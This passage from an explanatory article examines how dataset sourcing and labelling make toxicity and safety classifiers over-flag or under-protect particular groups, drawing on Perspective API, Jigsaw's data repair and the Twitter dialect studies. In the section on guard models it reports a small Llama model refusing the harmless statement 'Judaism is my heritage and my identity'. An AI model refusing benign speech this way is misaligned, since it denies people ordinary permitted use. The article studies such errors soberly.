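# How the sources of training data make AI safety classifiers err unevenly across groups

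## Safety classifiers, their training data and unequal error rates

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels content as harmful or harmless, or gives it a harm score. What counts as harm depends on the operator, and might include hate speech on a social network, sexual text in a collection of web pages, or a request to a chatbot for bomb-making instructions. Apart from simple word lists, these classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their mistakes depend partly on where the examples came from and who labelled them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly found classifiers that flag harmless speech by or about some groups more often than others, or that miss more of the abuse aimed at some groups than at others.

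### Where the classifiers work

The oldest use of safety classifiers is moderating posts. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, trace this use from spam filters and keyword blacklists to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook took down, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. Platforms began to rely much more on automation in 2020, when the pandemic reduced their human workforce, and they have not gone back.

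Language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta by mid-2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Those models learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas coverage was previously limited to about 80 languages. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some Meta staff told the Guardian the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do on average. Both accounts could be true, since the average error rate can fall while the rate in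 one language rises.

Classifiers are also used to filter the text that language models are trained on. Developers train these models on text scraped from the web, and many first run a pretraining filter, a word list or classifier that removes text they do not want. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge 500 sentences from such a scrape. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure overstates the everyday error because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed. Filtering errors are still harder to correct than moderation errors, since the author of a deleted post can appeal but people rarely notice that a page is missing from a training corpus.

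The newest use of safety classifiers is guarding chatbots. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model, and it checks what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Chatbots are also trained to refuse some requests themselves, and users see little difference between these refusals and a guard model's blocks. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, a small Llama model responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by refusing to produce anything discriminatory.

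### From a comment to a decision

A team building a dataset of toxic comments from a social network would waste most of its labelling budget if it read posts at random. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of Twitter. The team might instead search for words that often accompany abuse, such as "gay". That search would return many insults, but also harmless comments such as this invented one: "My gay uncle is hosting Christmas this year."

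Raters then label the batch according to written guidelines, often with three people rating each comment and a majority vote deciding the label. They correctly mark the comment about the uncle as harmless. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Because most of the examples containing "gay" are labeled toxic, the word comes to raise the score. Months later, somebody posts nearly the same sentence on a family forum, and the model gives it a score of 0.6. What happens to the post depends on the threshold the forum's operator picks, which is the score above which the operator treats content as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the forum hides the post.

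Real moderation systems can do more than hide content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists other responses, including age barriers, warnings, withheld recommendations and a queue for human review. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier using a taxonomy of harms, labelling instructions, quality control and active learning, in which an existing model helps pick the next items to label. Active learning is good at finding rare harms, but it also means that one model's scores influence what the next model learns from.

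The source of the data can skew the errors at several points in this process. The platform and search words determine whose speech enters the dataset and what other speech appears with it. A few prolific users can also dominate the data. Hartmann and colleagues note that in one well-known Twitter dataset, a single user wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single user wrote 90% of the racist ones. Raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect their labels, which matters most when they judge a dialect or an in-joke that is not theirs. In languages that the data covers poorly, a classifier may lack examples of harmful speech to learn from, or of ordinary speech to compare them with. When developers translate English examples or have a language model write new ones, the classifier learns from text that no speaker of the language produced.

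### Two error rates and a threshold

Four quantities describe how a classifier treats a group, and most confusion about them comes from the denominators.

- **False positive rate (FPR):** harmless items flagged, divided by all harmless items.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** harmful items missed, divided by all harmful items.
- **Base rate:** harmful items, divided by all items.
- **Precision:** harmful items flagged, divided by all flagged items. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value, or PPV.

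The false positive rate affects people who post harmless comments, the false negative rate affects people who receive abuse, and precision matters to moderators working through a queue of flags. Over-flagging means a higher false positive rate for speech by or about one group than for other speech, and under-protection means a higher false negative rate for harm aimed at a group or written in its language.

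Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. A single threshold for everybody is only as neutral as the scores it is applied to. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open multilingual toxicity classifier on deliberately hard sentences in eleven languages: harmless ones that resemble hate, and hateful ones without slurs or insults. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54.3% of the hateful sentences in French and 24.6% in Portuguese, and flagged 41.9% of the harmless sentences in French and 57.8% in Portuguese. It separated hateful from harmless sentences only slightly better than chance in both languages, so which error was more common in each depended largely on where the scores fell relative to 0.5.

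This is also why one error rate is not enough. In the same test a keyword list flagged none of the harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also missed all of the hate, because its Hindi entries were in another script. Anyone who looked only at false positives would have called Hindi speakers the best-served group of all. (Some researchers sidestep the threshold with AUC, the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, though a deployed system still needs a threshold.)

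### Writers, subjects and targets

Calling a classifier "biased against deaf people" could mean that it over-flags posts by deaf people, over-flags posts that mention them, or misses abuse aimed at them. Audits often conflate these errors, partly because the writers, subjects and targets of posts overlap. A deaf woman who writes about being deaf is both writer and subject, and she becomes a target if a hearing troll mocks her.

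The research on African American English concerns errors that depend on who wrote the text, since the dialect is the writer's own. Errors can also depend on which groups a text mentions. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, start from the finding that text classifiers produce disproportionate false positives on samples that mention demographic groups, whoever wrote them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports differences by the group under attack, with models often protecting prominent racial and religious groups better than they protect disabled people.

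Hartmann and colleagues sorted their test sentences by the group each one concerns, so a high false positive rate for "Black" in their results is a rate for text about Black people, whoever wrote it. Black users may well write much of this text and be harmed by the errors, but an auditor would have to know who wrote each post to show that.

### A word that was toxic somewhere else

An example shows how an ordinary dataset can produce an extreme error. In a hypothetical source of 10,000 comments, 1,000 are toxic. An identity term, a word that names a social group, appears in 100 of the 10,000 comments, and 60 of those 100 are toxic. A classifier trained on this source takes only one input, whether the term is present. It gives every comment with the term a score of 60%, the toxic share of those comments, and every other comment a score of about 9.5% (940 toxic out of 9,900). With a threshold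 of 50%, it flags every comment that contains the term, including the 40 that are not toxic.

On comments from the source itself, the classifier's errors hardly look alarming. It wrongly flags 40 of 9,000 harmless comments, an overall false positive rate of 0.4%. It catches only 60 of the 1,000 toxic comments, so it is close to useless, but a careless evaluator might accept it because its accuracy is 90.2%.

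Then a community forum installs the classifier, where people use the term about themselves. Of 1,000 forum comments with the term, 50 are toxic. The classifier flags all 1,000, including the 950 harmless ones, so its false positive rate on these comments is 100%, and 19 in 20 of its flags are wrong. The score of 60% correctly described the source, but the right figure for the forum was 5%.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the development population, on which engineers build and test a model, from the use population, on which it later runs. The two may differ. The gap can also depend on very little data. If the team had collected 21 more harmless comments containing the term, the toxic share would have been 60 out of 121, just under half, and the classifier would have flagged nothing.

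Real classifiers also use the rest of the sentence, so they seldom fail this completely. But the proportions in the example are plausible. In HateXplain, a public hate-speech dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech.

### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Suppose developers fix these problems and build a classifier that catches 80% of harmful content and wrongly flags 5% of harmless content in every group. Its flags will still be right much more often for some groups than for others, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of a group's content that is harmful. The table gives the results per 10,000 comments.

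| Base rate | Harmful comments | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.7% | 70 | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |

The same classifier's flags are correct 64% of the time when the base rate is 10%, but about 25% of the time when the base rate is 2%.

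The rates in the other rows come from practice. Hartmann and colleagues used test sets that were half hate and half non-hate, which is a sensible way to measure error rates but a poor guide to what share of flags will be correct in use. The two lowest rates are from *HateDay*, by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), who had raters label a random sample of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average across the languages and countries sampled, with 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India. The detectors they tested reached an average precision (precision averaged over the range of possible thresholds) of 9.4% on these tweets, against 40% on the academic datasets researchers normally use. The rarity of hate speech only partly explains the low precision. The detectors also could not tell offensive tweets from hateful ones, and nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring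 tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

The arithmetic in the table has a general form, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Let p be the base rate in a group of N items. The harmful items flagged number pN(1 − FNR). By the definition of precision, each of them comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless items flagged. Dividing that total by the (1 − p)N harmless items gives

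FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If the base rate p differs between two groups, a classifier cannot have the same FPR, FNR and PPV for both unless it makes no false positives. Suppose a moderator requires that, in each group, 64% of flags be correct and 80% of harmful posts be caught. The false positive rate is then 5% for a group with a 10% base rate and 0.9% for a group with a 2% base rate, so a harmless post from the first group is more than five times as likely to be flagged.

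Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that it wrongly rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the groups had different base rates of reoffending, 51% for the black defendants in the data and 39% for the white defendants. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for calibrated scores, where a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance in every group. Such scores can have balanced errors across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

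*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly reconciles calibration with equal error rates by keeping the score calibrated and equalizing error rates only in the decisions based on it. A numerical example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the drawbacks of this approach. Two groups have base rates of 50% and 30% and a perfectly calibrated score. At a common threshold of 0.50, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and lowers its false negative rate to 26.6%, both close to the first group's. But by Chouldechova's formula, only 54% of flags on the second group are then correct, against 73% for the first, and the second group's harmless members are wrongly flagged more often than before. A platform would also need to know which group each post belongs to.

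Someone has to choose which measure of equality to use, and the choice is contested. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a developer can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate by making the predictions for it worse, which doesn't help the group. These are good reasons not to aim for equality on a single metric, but weaker reasons to stop reporting that metric, especially in moderation, where the base rate comes from raters' labels and may contain the bias under investigation. The choice should also depend on how flags are used. If flagged posts are deleted automatically, the false positive rate deserves the most attention; if they only go into a review queue, precision matters more and missed abuse becomes the larger worry.

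### Finding a gap and finding its cause

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, and collecting more data on women changes nothing because the model learned from skewed human ratings. The two disparities looked alike but needed different remedies, so Suresh and Guttag object to "biased data" as an explanation because it covers too many different faults to help anyone fix one. The phrase remains popular. A 2025 joint declaration by rapporteurs of the United Nations and three regional bodies, which York and McSherry quote, warns of "inherently biased datasets" in AI moderation. This is plausible in general, but it needs evidence for any particular system.

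The question to put to every case is therefore this: does the evidence show only a disparity, or also that the data caused it?

Chance alone can produce a gap in measured error rates between groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test has 100 cases per language, the measured rates for the best and worst languages will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Raw flag rates can also mislead. Among web sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Establishing a gap in errors would also require checking how many of the sentences in each set were harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* makes the same point about refusals, because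 some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a test set and others in the benign part.

Tracing the cause is harder and depends mostly on access to the training data and the model. Hartmann and colleagues ran a black-box audit, sending text to commercial services and studying the scores without seeing the training data. They could swap one identity word for another and see how the score changed. They suggest that most sentences containing the word "gay" in the training sets must be labeled as hate, which is a reasonable guess they couldn't check. With an open dataset, a researcher can count those labels. Even if the data is skewed, the model might have learned the same association elsewhere, such as from the general web text on which developers first trained it. The best evidence comes from changing the examples or labels, training the same model again, and seeing whether the gap in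 error rates changes.

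## Perspective API and comments that name a group

Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, ran an experiment of this kind on the type of model behind Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1. Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia and opened in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Its failures are unusually well known, partly because Jigsaw itself published some of the first ones.

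### What the talk pages contained

Jigsaw's data came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss, and often argue about, changes to articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset of 127,820 of these comments. Raters labelled a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make a reader leave the discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise.

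Early classifiers trained on these labels gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, which Data Council hosts online, list other examples. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

To find the cause, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. The two percentages after each term in the table come from their counts. The last two columns are estimates calculated from those percentages, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set from the same source. These estimates are rough for rare terms because the published percentages are rounded.

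| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Number of comments with the term | Toxic share of those comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 640 | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 80 | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 260 | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 50 | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 25 | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 130 | 19% |
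| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 770 | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 40 | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 40 | 3% |

In the training dataset, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were probably toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall. Jigsaw used a convolutional neural network, which can in principle use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a self-description. But a network learns to do this only if ignoring those words causes errors in training. The dataset had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" that could cause such errors, and about 25 comments containing "transgender", whether toxic or harmless.

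A high score can even benefit a commenter. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that reviews all comments before publishing them, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner than comments without it.

### The repair

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the shortage of harmless comments containing these terms by adding harmless text that used them. Such comments were hard to find on Wikipedia's talk pages, so the researchers took passages from its articles and assumed they were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of these passages as a check, and 99.5% were non-toxic.

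They also had to account for length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. Adding long passages would have done little to correct how it scored a short sentence like "I am a gay man". They sorted the comments into length bands and, for each over-represented term, added enough harmless text in each band to bring the toxic share of comments containing that term into line with the rest of the dataset. This took 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original number of comments. By the estimates in the table, about 3,200 of these would have been for "gay" alone.

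To test the repair, they trained the same network on three datasets:

- **Baseline:** the original comments.
- **Repaired:** the original comments and the 4,620 passages with identity terms.
- **Control:** the original comments and 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles.

Dixon and colleagues needed the control because encyclopedia articles are much more polite than talk pages, so adding polite text might have changed the scores regardless of topic. They trained each version ten times so that the result would not depend on one lucky run.

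Most identity terms appear too rarely in ordinary comments to give reliable error rates, so the researchers wrote templates and inserted the terms to make test sentences. A harmless template was "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and a toxic one was "[term] people are gross and universally terrible". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because sentences from the same template differ only in the term, any difference between their scores must come from the term.

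For each model, they chose the threshold at which the false positive rate equals the false negative rate on ordinary comments. They measured how unevenly the model treated the terms by adding up the differences

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing term t. A model that treats every term alike has a total of zero. The total was 74.13 for the baseline, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the repaired model. (About 50 differences between rates cannot add up to 74, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs.) The targeted passages therefore reduced the spread by 29%, and the random ones did not reduce it at all.

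The repair did not obviously make the model worse in other ways. The same total for false negatives fell from 36.73 to 30.73, even though Dixon and colleagues had added only harmless text. The model's AUC on ordinary comments went from 0.960 to 0.959.

### Scores that are too high for one group

These totals depend on the threshold, and Perspective's customers choose their own. AUC, which measures how often toxic comments outscore harmless ones, needs no threshold. But an auditor who calculates it only on comments about one group can miss the problem that Jigsaw had found. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) therefore calculate it in three ways in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They call comments that mention a group the "subgroup", all other comments the "background", and toxic comments "positive".

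- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments from the subgroup. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
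- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments from the subgroup. A low value means that abuse in comments about the group often scores below harmless comments elsewhere, which leads to false negatives.

Here is a small example with invented scores for twelve comments.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
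| Subgroup | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Within the subgroup, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares each of the three toxic background comments with each of the three harmless subgroup comments, which gives nine pairs. The toxic comment at 0.60 outscores one of the harmless comments, the one at 0.70 outscores two, and the one at 0.80 outscores all three. The toxic comment therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, for a BPSN AUC of 0.67.

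Because the BPSN AUC is low, no single threshold works for both the background comments and those about the group. A threshold of 0.55 perfectly separates abusive from harmless comments in the background but flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. Raising the threshold to 0.82 no longer flags those comments but misses all the abuse in the background. If the subgroup's scores were too low instead, the BNSP AUC would fall.

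A smaller shift can leave all three values near 1, because toxic comments still outscore harmless ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares harmless comments with harmless ones and toxic comments with toxic ones. For harmless comments, it is the probability that one from the subgroup outscores one from the background, minus one half. A value of 0 means no shift, and 0.5 means that every harmless comment from the subgroup outscores every harmless comment from the background, as in the example. In one of their simulations, the subgroup's scores had the same averages as the background's but were much more spread out, and none of the measures, including the average equality gap, showed a problem.

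### From TOXICITY@1 to TOXICITY@6

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first version of Perspective's classifier, TOXICITY@1, and the newest at the time, TOXICITY@6, which included the repair. The table shows the results on the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 1 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
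| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The 0.43 for "homosexual" means that a harmless sentence containing the word was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about some other group. By version 6, this happened only 9% of the time.

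The gaps for harmless sentences changed much less. In version 6, a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence with another term about 97% of the time. The scores had usually moved down far enough to fall below those of real abuse, but they had not joined the scores of other harmless sentences. A forum with a low threshold could therefore still have flagged many of them. For "queer", "bisexual" and "black" the gap even grew. (This doesn't prove that their scores rose, because the gap is relative and would also grow if scores for other terms fell.)

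Template sentences are much simpler than real conversation, so Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters judged every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also noted which groups the comment mentioned. They caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that contain no term on the list. Raters marked 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality, so the imbalance also existed outside Wikipedia.

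On these real comments, the classifiers treated groups less evenly than on the templates. The scores were most skewed towards toxicity for groups that people often attack online, including Black, gay and Jewish people. Version 6 was less biased than version 1 for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated the added text. The change was much smaller across comments of all lengths, though version 1 had also been less biased on those than on short comments. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about those groups.

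### How much the imbalance explains

Jigsaw's evidence that the training data caused the errors is strong. Its researchers could count the words in the data, change the data and train the same network again. Their control also showed that not just any extra Wikipedia text would have helped. The comparison of Perspective's versions is weaker evidence, since Jigsaw may have changed other things between them. But the improvements came mostly where Jigsaw had added text, as one would expect if the imbalance caused the errors.

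Still, 71% of the spread in false positives remained after the repair, so the experiment accounts for only part of the problem. Some of the remaining spread may be because encyclopedia prose is a poor substitute for harmless comments. For example, a sentence about the history of gay rights does little to help a network classify a forum post in which someone introduces himself as gay.

The word counts also predict poorly which terms fared worst. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "lesbian" only two and a half times, yet version 1 had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 for "queer" and 0.67 for "lesbian". "Bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than overall, but harmless sentences containing it still scored higher than most other harmless sentences. The classifier may have applied what it learned about "gay" to words used in similar sentences. A few dozen comments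 per term may also be too few for the counts to be reliable, or version 1 may have been trained on somewhat different data.

The experiment also doesn't show why the data was unbalanced. Borkan and colleagues list three possible sources of such bias: the mix of people who post online, the prejudices of the raters, and the way developers select comments for labelling. Adding harmless text could offset bias from all three, so the repair's success doesn't show which were responsible. Testing the raters' influence requires changing the raters, as later researchers did with specialised rater pools.

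### Drag queens and white nationalists

People outside Jigsaw could study only the scores. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database describes an audit in which Perspective tended to label terms such as "African-American", "Jew", "women" and "feminist" as toxic. Perspective also wrongly flagged words such as "die" in civil comments, and "Dick" where it could be a name.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to compare the toxicity levels of tweets from prominent drag queens in the United States with those of tweets from white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. To explain this, the researchers draw on earlier work in linguistics about "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults in a friendly way, partly to cope with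 hostility. When they read the tweets, they found that Perspective had failed to account for social context and had misclassified words that are usually offensive but had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech.

Jigsaw's repair probably would not fix this. It added harmless text from Wikipedia articles containing words such as "gay", but the problem here was insults that were not meant as insults, and Wikipedia articles contain very few of those.

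Comparing accounts' average scores does not measure how often the classifier errs. Suppose a drag queen and a white nationalist each post 100 tweets. All of hers score 0.30. Ninety of his score 0.10 and ten score 0.95, for an average of 0.185. Her average is higher, but a platform that deletes every tweet scoring above 0.90 would delete ten of his and none of hers.

An average also mixes two errors, because a white nationalist can get a low score by stating his views politely. Part of the difference between the accounts may therefore come from hatred that Perspective missed rather than harmless jokes that it flagged. A low score for polite racism is arguably not even an error, since Jigsaw set out to measure toxicity rather than hate speech. The study is good evidence that toxicity scores are a bad way to decide whose account is dangerous, and its close reading makes it credible that Perspective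 misjudged drag queens' speech. Like other black-box audits, the study cannot show that the training data was responsible.

### The end of the service

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool, and Jigsaw's turn to new challenges. Jigsaw offers customers no direct help with moving to another service.

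The closure also affects researchers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 evaluated language models with it, 50 measured toxicity in online discussions, and 29 filtered training text.

A measuring instrument needs to stay the same from one measurement to the next, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier test on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text snippets used to check whether language models continue them with toxic text. When researchers rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell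 by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. Retraining can be useful, since slurs change and errors need fixing, but without version numbers a researcher could mistake a change in Perspective for a change in the language models being tested.

Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's disparities as "measurable but not explicable". Other researchers had found, for example, that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could not find out whether such gaps came from the raters, their instructions or the text they labelled, because Jigsaw had not documented who the raters were. The public instructions also don't match the official definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful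 or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. Raters could mark a comment as toxic if either was true. This looser rule could plausibly have led them to mark more rude but friendly comments as toxic, though nobody outside Jigsaw can check how often that happened.

Dixon and colleagues thoroughly explained the errors on "gay" in a model trained on about 128,000 English comments. Perspective later covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records, and no comparable experiment exists for that system.

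Perspective's errors could also spread to other systems. Suppose Perspective gives a harmless joke between two drag queens a toxicity score of 0.8. A researcher who uses Perspective to label data marks the joke as toxic, and a classifier trained on that data learns to flag similar jokes. A company that filters its training corpus with Perspective removes the joke, so its language model trains on less speech of this kind. If the company also grades the language model with Perspective, a model that never makes such jokes gets a better grade. All of this could happen without a person reading the joke.

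Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used Perspective for each of these purposes, and they argue that using it for several at once amplifies its biases. The mechanism is convincing, but they did not measure the size of the effect, and they acknowledge that their case rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They also caution that the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective is worse than its competitors, most of which have published much less about themselves.

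Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and published the results. Researchers will be able to reanalyse those scores, but without the model they won't be able to test how changing one word in a sentence affects its score. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release its versions of the model for each language, along with the instructions given to raters. Some of Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after the service ends, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. Its developers warn in the documentation of bias towards vulnerable minorities.

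## Twitter abuse datasets and African American English

A classifier can penalise people for how they write, even if they never mention a group. The best-known case involves African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. In 2019, two teams found that classifiers trained on public collections of abusive tweets flagged AAE far more often than other English. Because the collections were public, researchers could look for the cause in the tweets and their labels.

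### Choosing and labelling the tweets

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes five English datasets, usually named after their creators.

| Dataset | How the creators found tweets | Who labelled them | Tweets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy (2016) | 17 terms they considered hateful | The creators, with an outside reviewer | 16,849 | Racism, sexism, neither |
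| Waseem (2016) | The same collection, partly relabelled | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 6,909 | The same, plus "both" |
| Davidson (2017) | Terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms | Crowdworkers | 24,783 | Hate speech, offensive, neither |
| Golbeck (2017) | 10 keywords and phrases | The creators | 20,360 | Harassment or not |
| Founta (2018) | Random tweets, plus negative ones with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | 91,951 | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal |

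Hatebase contains terms that are common in AAE, so the Davidson dataset ended up with many tweets in AAE, most of them containing words that other people find rude. The crowdworkers who labeled the Founta dataset saw only the text of each tweet, without the author's profile or the conversation around it. A worker who sees only "I saw his ass yesterday" may not know that in AAE "his ass" can simply mean "him". Davidson and colleagues add that 48% of the Founta workers were in Venezuela, and that the dataset's creators did not consider whether the workers understood English well enough for the task.

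A classifier can learn the wrong patterns from tweets collected with search terms, even if every label is right. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined the Waseem–Hovy dataset, then the most popular abusive language dataset. One account had written 1,915 of its racist tweets, or 99%, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. (Hartmann and colleagues give slightly different figures for what appears to be the same dataset.) A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset by learning one person's style and favourite topics.

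The sexist tweets were often about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "announcer" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 random new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. The dataset had too few ordinary tweets about sport, much as Jigsaw's talk pages had too few harmless comments containing "gay".

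### How dialect and labels went together

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied the Davidson and Founta datasets. Neither dataset records who wrote a tweet or in what dialect, so the researchers used an existing model to estimate the dialect. Its developers had matched 60 million tweets, by location, to census data on race and ethnicity, then trained the model to identify which words were typical of which population. For a new tweet, the model estimates the probability that the text is in each of four varieties, including AAE and white-aligned English.

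In the Davidson dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.41 with the label "neither". (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) Raters did not associate AAE with the most serious label, "hate speech", which had a correlation of −0.06. In the Founta dataset, AAE had a correlation of 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

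Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets excluded from training. The table shows how often each network gave a tweet a particular label when the raters had not.

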